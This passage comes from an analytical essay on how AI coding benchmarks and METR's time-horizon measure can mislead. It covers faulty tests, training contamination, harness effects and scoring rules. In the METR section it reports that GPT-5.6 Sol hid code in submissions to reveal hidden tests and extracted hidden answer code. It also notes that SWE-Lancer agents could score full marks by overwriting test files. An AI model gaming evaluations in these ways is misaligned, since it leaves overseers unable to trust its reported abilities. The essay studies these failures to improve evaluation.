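In 49 of these problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details the issue did not mention. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints when it draws diagrams. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behavior. In another 26 problems, the tests were too wide. For example, a developer of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues at once, and the benchmark describes only one of them to the model but tests for all three. The last seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

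In its summary, OpenAI says all 82 problems have tests that reject correct solutions, but its detailed account also includes faults in the problem descriptions. The summary's wording clearly fits only the first two groups, which total 75 problems.

A flawless programmer who failed all 82 problems would lose 82/500, or 16.4 points, and score 83.6%. With 75 problems, the loss would still be 15 points. The best models were already at 80.9%, so they may have had very little room to improve, even though about a fifth of the problems seemed to remain. However, 16.4 points is the maximum loss from these 82 problems. A programmer might happen to choose the name `get_annotation`, or guess it from the style of the surrounding code.

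The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and tests that reject correct patches are one cause of failure, so faulty problems were bound to be overrepresented. If 59.4% of all 500 problems were faulty, that would be 297, and a flawless programmer who failed them all would score 40.6%, about half of what the best models achieved. The audit supports a lower figure of at least 82 in 500. It did not cover the other 362 problems. Few of those can have tests that are much too strict, since o3 regularly passed them, but some may have tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures will not find.

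Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems, or 25 to 50, are flawed. One of its reasons was that the projects had accepted the original fix for every issue in the set. But this shows only that each issue has one good solution, not that the tests would accept a different one.

A small check by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, also found few wrongly rejected patches. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue, though with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI had examined whether a test would reject some correct patch, while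 METR examined whether it had rejected one in practice. Because a model can write a bad patch for a problem that also has a faulty test, faulty tests may lower real models' scores by much less than the 16.4 points by which they could lower a flawless model's.

### Wrong patches that pass

Tests can also be too lenient. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests for the benchmark and ran them on both the developers' fixes and the AI systems' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers judged whether the original tests were insufficient. They found insufficient tests for 26 of the 500 problems. One of these problems required a curve-fitting function to handle missing values. The original test covered only the case where both variables had missing values, so a patch passed even though it crashed when only one variable had them.

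The team also found errors in the program that reads the test results. After correcting them and adding its own tests, the team found that 169 patches previously counted as successes were wrong. The method can find lenient tests only for problems that at least one AI system has solved, which were 81.6% of the set at the time.

These corrections changed the ranks of 11 of the 45 systems on the leaderboard (24.4%), but the top score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%, where the first two systems tied. Many systems had nearly equal scores, so small corrections were enough to reorder them. Lenient marking was therefore a serious problem for deciding which system was best, but a minor one for judging whether the best systems could solve about half of the problems.

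A correct patch that fails the tests and a wrong patch that passes them cancel out in a model's overall score, but in a comparison between two models these errors cancel only if both models have the same mixture of them.

### Answers the models had already seen

The issues, fixes and related discussions are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

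Thirty-one problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the preceding six months. Some of these successes may have been good guesses. But if GPT-5.2 solved many of them from memory, it had an advantage over an equally skilled model that had never seen the fixes. In that case, the strict tests increase the advantage from leaked answers, because passing requires a detail that a model can only get from memory.

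OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per problem. The three were a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems. Gemini recited part of one problem's description and the corrected line of code when given little more than the problem's identification number.

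The published examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material during training. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix when it wrote the questions, but OpenAI used a second model to check that the questions did not reveal too much, and its staff reviewed the published examples. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. This is plausible, but the examples do not show how much exposure raised the scores, and OpenAI did not report how many problems were affected for each model.

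Contamination would weaken the generalization link even if every patch were marked correctly. Suppose a model can solve 60% of issues it has never seen and has memorized the fixes for 150 of the 500 problems. It solves those 150 and 60% of the other 350, which makes 360 correct patches and a score of 72%. The usual 95% interval around that score runs from about 68% to 76%, well above the model's true rate of 60% on new issues, because the interval accounts only for random sampling error.

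An overall percentage doesn't reveal any of these problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that broken questions and leaked answers only become visible when researchers publish each response to each question. The paper assembles more than 10.7 million such responses from existing benchmarks. On SWE-bench, for example, Yu and colleagues could only find the wrong patches by examining a public archive, and they had to leave out systems that had not supplied any patches.

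### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch may correctly fix an unseen issue and still be one that no project would want. METR's main study tested this extrapolation directly by asking four active maintainers whether they would merge patches, meaning add them to their project's main code. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

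Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the score from automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half the patches that passed the tests.

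| Measure | Gap between tests and maintainers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for the human acceptance rate | 24.2 points | 2.7 |
| Not adjusted | 34.9 points | 2.2 |
| Adjusted, leading models only | 20.6 points | 3.0 |

The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could be wrong by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. A model with an unadjusted rate of 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere between about 42% and 62%. However, the gap appears in all three projects, and it is also there without the adjustment. METR was less confident in its finding that the gap had widened by 9.6 points a year. When it counted only the leading models, that trend shrank to much less than its standard error.

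Which link failed depends on why the maintainers rejected a patch. Some rejected patches that did not solve the problem or that broke other code. In those cases the scoring link failed, because the tests should have caught the faults. Others objected to wordy code or to code that ignored the project's conventions. The tests had marked these patches correctly, and the mistake would be to assume that a working patch is an acceptable one. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so ranking models by acceptance could produce a different order from ranking them by tests.

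METR did not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review, and better instructions might fix many complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Even so, the study shows that a score of 60% on the benchmark does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues without further help.

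The problems are also small. In METR's sample, the original fixes changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR study looked at changes averaging more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model. A model whose patches pass tests also may not save developers time. METR reported that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools in early 2025, when the best models solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

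### The replacement had the same fault

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety chose SWE-bench Pro for a dashboard intended to inform discussions of AI safety. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's public part as 731 tasks in four programming languages. When OpenAI tested SWE-bench Pro for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete fix.

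Within eight months, the best score on those 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited the benchmark and published the results in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined the tasks and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

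These percentages refer to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. They could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same detail.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks have lenient tests that let incomplete work through, and the engineers considered this the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may also have guessed unstated requirements or remembered them. Correcting a model's score therefore requires grading the sound tasks separately, rather than subtracting the broken ones from the total.

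OpenAI has an interest in this because it sells models that compete on these leaderboards, and it was building its own private tests when it rejected the public one. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are, especially those with open models. But OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had helped create, it used its own model as the first example of contamination, and it later retracted its own advice. Outsiders can also check its specific examples, such as the pylint tests that import a function not named in the issue, though the totals depend more on OpenAI's judgement.

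| Who did the audit | What they examined | Their position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 often failed | Co-creator of the benchmark and seller of competing models |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks by filter, 286 in detail | Seller of competing models that had recommended the benchmark |
| Yu and colleagues | Patches from 45 AI systems | University researchers presenting their own method for finding such errors |
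| METR | 296 patches for 95 problems | Evaluation organisation with no model on the leaderboard |

### How often anyone checks the marking

Problems like SWE-bench's are common in benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for these benchmarks with two conditions. The first is that a task should be solvable only by an agent that has the ability being tested. The second, the scoring link, is that the marking should report success only when the agent has succeeded. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated the first condition and seven violated the second. Two of these researchers had also worked on UTBoost.

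On the airline part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, because those tasks asked for something impossible and the marking only checked that nothing had changed. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the test files. Errors also lowered scores, as when one agent lost 28 points on OSWorld's web browsing section because websites used in the benchmark had changed since its release.

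In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 of them (47%) reported no measure of agreement between markers that corrects for chance agreement. He chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so 47% is not an estimate for the whole field, and five of the 55 had no ratings to check. His wider claim, that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable measure, an incomplete one or none, is less secure, because Caban and three language models coded the papers separately and often disagreed about what counted as unsuitable.

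When researchers do compare automatic marking with human judgement, the results can be poor. Caban cites a preprint by Gurram that measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two people was 0.835. Agreement with human judgement was 0.567 for a language model and 0.049 for a simple search for expected words. Some recent work does better. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which follows the checklist, describes an auditing agent that inspects every run for cheating. The paper also compares the agent's judgements with those of people.

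A unit test gives the same patch the same mark every time and has no second marker to disagree with it, so measures of agreement cannot reveal its faults. Caban gives the example of a program that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France, and so accepts an answer that denies Paris is the capital. The pylint test would likewise reject a correct patch with a different function name every time.

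### Do the errors multiply?

Caban also proposes a formula for how faults combine. V₁ describes how well the tasks represent the ability in question, V₂ how well simulated users match real ones, and V₃ how well the marking agrees with an independent standard. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and the validity of the whole evaluation is supposed to satisfy

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, the evaluation retains at most 42% of it (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75).

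The formula rests on a sound idea, that several moderate faults together can do more damage than any one of them suggests. But the upper limit is the lowest single value, here 0.7, not the product. As in the algebra example, multiplying is right only if the faults are independent. Caban calls the formula a conceptual model, not a proved theorem, but maintains that the product is an upper limit even when the faults are related.

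The faults in SWE-bench are clearly related, since remembered answers help models pass tests that are too strict. Caban also defines the three values as different kinds of quantity (a distance between two distributions of tasks, a correlation and a coefficient of agreement), so it is unclear what their product would measure.

Caban sets V₁ for SWE-bench at 0.59 because, he writes, better tests changed 41% of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. In Yu and colleagues' results, 41% is the figure for SWE-bench Lite, a separate set of 300 problems, and the figure for Verified is 24.4%. Both are percentages of systems whose rank changed, not of tasks that were invalid. Tests were insufficient for 5.2% of Verified problems, which would give 0.95 under Caban's own rule of subtracting the failure rate from one. He acknowledges that the checklist classifies this fault as a marking problem, which would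 place it under V₃. He leaves V₃ undefined for SWE-bench because its tests have no second marker, so he calculates no total for the benchmark.

### The claim that survives

The evidence supports a fairly narrow claim. By early 2026, the best models could produce patches that passed the hidden tests for about four in five of 500 mostly small issues from well-known Python projects, and they had seen some of the answers before. Stronger claims fail at different links:

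| Claim | Weakest link | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot solve the problems it failed | Scoring | At least 82 of the 138 problems that o3 often failed were faulty |
| Model A codes better than model B, which scored two points less | Scoring | Two points are only ten problems, and the errors need not affect both models equally |
| The model would solve 80% of new issues in the same projects | Generalization | It had seen some of the fixes, and nobody knows how many |
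| Maintainers would accept 80% of its patches | Extrapolation | They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed |
| The model can do software engineering | Extrapolation | The benchmark leaves out large changes, revision after review and most programming languages |

Which errors matter most depends on the decision being made. A company choosing a coding assistant should worry most about leaked answers, lenient tests and patches that maintainers would reject, because these make a model look more useful than it is. For a safety team trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous level of skill, overly strict tests are more dangerous because they mark correct patches wrong and so hide ability. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly for this kind of safety assessment.

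## METR's time horizon: test conditions, scoring rules and too few long tasks

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show how long the solved problems would have taken a person. METR, which also ran the study with maintainers, rates models by the length of task they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured as the time a skilled person needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and researchers, forecasters and journalists now often quote METR's chart of rising horizons. Many of them shorten a result to something like "this model can do five-hour tasks".

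### From human hours to a curve

The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can mark. The first version of the test had 170 tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to complete each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A very slow attempt affects this mean less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

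The model then attempts each task about six times, and every run counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to these results, which gives the chance of success p on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. METR chooses the values of h and β that fit the model's results best. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

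t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4.

METR's time horizon does not measure how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with a five-hour horizon may never work for five hours.

### A five-hour horizon

On the older set of 170 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two figures determine the slope:

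27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

With this slope, each doubling of task length multiplies Opus 4.5's odds of failure by 2^0.58, or about 1.5. For the average model on METR's tasks, the factor is about 1.8, calculated from the average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Because Opus 4.5's curve is so shallow, the model has a fair chance of completing very long tasks and an appreciable risk of failing short ones.

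| Time a skilled person needs | Chance of success the curve gives Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

A manager who gave Opus 4.5 ten five-hour tasks should expect about five failures and would have to check all ten to find them, though someone who hears that a model "can do five-hour tasks" probably expects it to finish most of them. Opus 4.5 would fail even one-hour tasks more than a quarter of the time. In a post on the limits of the method, one of its developers at METR (2026) wrote that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. At 98%, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 22 seconds. That figure is only a calculation, since METR says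 that measuring reliability near 99% would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in each group could safely delegate some of them, but the horizon doesn't show which tasks those are.

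### Three scores for a model that cheats

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used code it had concealed in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

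METR's usual rule is to mark such runs as failures. It also calculated the horizon under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the scoring. According to Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a 24-fold increase takes roughly 20 months.

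An invented example shows why none of the three rules is always correct. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly, and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards those runs. Without cheating, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of those four, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Discarding the runs gives the right rate only if it would have solved two of them. If the model mostly cheats when it is stuck, discarding those runs mostly removes attempts it would have failed, which makes it look too capable.

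The best scoring rule therefore depends on the decision, as it did with SWE-bench's faulty tests. A company that wants finished work should count cheating as failure. A safety team that did the same could underestimate the model, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work properly. However, counting the cheating runs as successes credits the model with hours of work that it skipped. Stealing an answer may also take skill, but METR did not time people doing that.

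METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The two higher ones are also far outside the range of the test, which has no task longer than 30 hours. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The scoring link therefore fails for GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of whether the tasks resemble real work.

METR still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This is a separate argument that depends on trusting OpenAI's figures. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

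### How a better performance can lower the score

Even when the marks are right, the time horizon can be wrong, because METR calculates it by fitting a curve to them. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in this step in March. The fitting had included regularization, a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake had also made 80% horizons generally too low. Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons of 289 and 27 minutes date from before the correction, so the real gap between them is probably somewhat smaller.

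The curve can still mislead without the penalty. A logistic curve with a normal slope predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to give those failures a higher probability. METR demonstrated the effect by taking the results of a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

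METR then tried other reasonable curves. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A simpler version that gives all models the same slope was among the best at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting. Most of these results stayed within METR's published intervals. Aggregation is therefore a weakness, but a smaller one than the treatment of cheating. It affects the 80% figure most, because METR fits only two parameters and does not measure the 80% point separately, so that figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

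### Five long tasks

The intervals are so wide mainly because there are few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only five take a person 16 hours or longer. When METR (2026) introduced the suite, it reported that 31 tasks take 8 hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and 1970s to study uncertainty in scores, which may vary with the tasks, the marker, the day, or chance differences between attempts. Evaluators can use it to estimate how much each source contributes, then calculate how much precision they would gain from more tasks, markers or attempts.

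Suppose a model can solve half of all tasks that take people 16 hours or longer. If it attempts five independent tasks once each, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/5), or about 22 percentage points. It could easily solve only one of the five, or as many as four.

Repeating the same tasks helps little, because more runs reduce only the variance that comes from chance differences between runs. Suppose GPT-5's pattern applies, so that the model always solves a third of such tasks, never solves another third, and solves the remaining third half the time. Chance differences between runs then account for one third of the total variance, and differences between tasks account for the other two thirds.

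| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 1 run each | 5 | 22 points |
| 5 tasks, 6 runs each | 30 | 19 points |
| 5 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 18 points |
| 30 tasks, 1 run each | 30 | 9 points |

Thirty runs on thirty tasks are far more informative than thirty runs on five tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are unrelated, but METR's tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks.

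METR's intervals do take this into account. METR repeatedly draws new random samples from its task families, its tasks and the model's attempts, and recalculates the horizon each time. For Opus 4.5 on the older suite, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, around an estimate of 12 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little left to set an upper limit with. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

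A few tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR has published the contents of about 15% of its tasks. When it left these out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems. METR thinks the model probably did well on them because it is good at that kind of optimization problem, not because it had seen the solutions in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization.

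The intervals do not include errors in the human times, which can be large. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take 4. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too high, since some tasks rank among the longest only because someone overestimated them. A rough correction for this reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR has little confidence in the size of the correction and could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

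*How to game the METR plot* objects that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' horizons in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have improved its result by training on those topics, even without meaning to. Replying to a similar criticism in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors said the team had made about as few tasks as would give acceptable error bars. METR's post on the method's limits adds that writing and timing tasks is very expensive, and that the number of tasks was sufficient at first but had become a problem as models improved.

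### The same model on two harnesses

Test conditions can also change a score. METR examined this in January 2026, when it replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the older tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with Inspect, while the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Two of the five models compared had significantly higher task scores with Vivaria. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

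ARC-AGI-3 is a much more extreme case. Its abstract, turn-based games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, for the same model on the same day in September 2026.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations so that the model can continue them. OpenAI designed these features for its models. They affect the score more than the amount of reasoning does. With reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with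 $26,000.

Both scores are accurate, but they support different claims. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' Standard scores. That figure may understate what Astra can do for someone using OpenAI's own software. The Provider Adapter tests the model together with that software's features, so 99.9% supports a claim about the combination.

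TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many outlets, including TNW itself, quickly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that retained reasoning and compaction greatly improved the company's results, so the older model could also have made some of the apparent jump from 7.8% to 99.9%.

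METR combines elements of both approaches. It gives all models the same tasks, but tries out harnesses on a small separate set of tasks and chooses a suitable one for each model, sometimes the developer's own. This gives each model a better chance to show what it can do. But a time horizon is always a result for a model together with the software around it, so a difference between two horizons may partly reflect the different harnesses.

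### From clean tasks to messy work

Claims that AI will soon replace programmers or researchers depend on extrapolation, and METR's own evidence counts against reading its time horizons directly as the length of real work that models can do. In the original study, models did worse on tasks METR calls messier. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Similarly, maintainers rejected about half the SWE-bench patches that had passed automatic tests.

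METR's task times also come from testers who start with no knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. An engineer who already knows the code might do the same task in a fraction of the time, so a task that METR rates at five hours often takes an experienced employee less.

METR found similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The measure hardly works for some collections of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. If price is a fair guide to the hours involved, longer jobs were no harder for the model. METR's developer wrote that he still did not know why.

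In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He points to differences between the tasks and real work that the original paper itself listed: a program marks every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, and few involve scarce resources or severe penalties for mistakes. He also objects that METR's human completion times come from a small, biased sample of its own peers.

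METR accepts much of this. The metric's developer agrees that the tasks are cleaner than real work, and adds that companies can train their models on almost anything a program can mark, so such benchmarks tend to overstate the models' abilities. But he defends the trend. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error in one model's horizon also matters less for the trend than for that model. On Time Horizon 1.1, horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or about six and a half doublings in 32 months. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half as long, the average doubling time over this period would be just under six months instead of about five.

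This defence works against errors that affect all models alike. It is weaker if METR has overestimated mainly how long the longest tasks take, because only recent models can do those tasks and the trend would then look too steep. The developer reports that a colleague at METR raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025. Changing the task suite also shortened the doubling time measured since 2023, from 165 days to 131. Rapid exponential growth on tasks of this kind is well supported, but the evidence for a recent acceleration is weaker.

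In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to argue that METR's time horizons are far too long for real work. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with 80% horizons that are 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam derived those longer horizons from a general index of AI capability; METR did not measure them. He also mentions an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If the companies' figures refer to specialists and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps would shrink to about 3 and 4. Part of his discrepancy may therefore come from different ways of counting human time. Even the smaller gaps would matter to someone planning to replace staff.

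METR has tried to measure performance on real work more directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each one-percent improvement. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimized record. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1% and 1.5%. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve equal improvements. It came to between $0 and $3,300, so people were the better value at budgets above $3,300. This is only one project, and the estimate of human costs relies partly on interviews with two contributors, but METR did not invent the task for a benchmark.

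### The November 2026 suite

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

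The older measurements were unreliable above 16 hours because they had too few long tasks, so adding longer tasks is the right remedy. How well these tasks support the new figure depends on how many there are, how many of them people have completed while being timed, and how METR treated runs in which the models cheated. Because the tasks have changed, subtracting GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours from the new result would not show how much models improved in five months.

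The open-ended tasks test the extrapolation link, and the models did much worse on them. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A claim that AI can do a week of research work would need evidence from tasks like these, where nobody can write the answer key in advance.

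## ImageNet: a claim about progress that survives only for rankings

METR's defenders trust the trend in its time horizons more than any single horizon. Computer vision has a much longer record of model comparisons that held up when the scores themselves did not. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and in its annual contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "fountain" or "pier". Between 2010 and 2015, the lowest error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat the other entries by about 11 percentage points, which helped make neural networks the standard approach. Researchers came to treat falling error on ImageNet as progress in image classification generally.

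In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) ask when that conclusion is justified. They condense Kane's approach into four steps: define the inference, specify conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, and limit the inference to what the evidence supports.

They examine the inference that a model's error rate on ImageNet reflects its error rate on image classification in general. This inference needs a generalization link to more photographs like ImageNet's, an extrapolation link to other image datasets, and a link to image classification as a task. They call the last link "conceptualization", and it corresponds to the construct link.

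### Two kinds of error

The empirical error of a model f is its average error on the n photographs in the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

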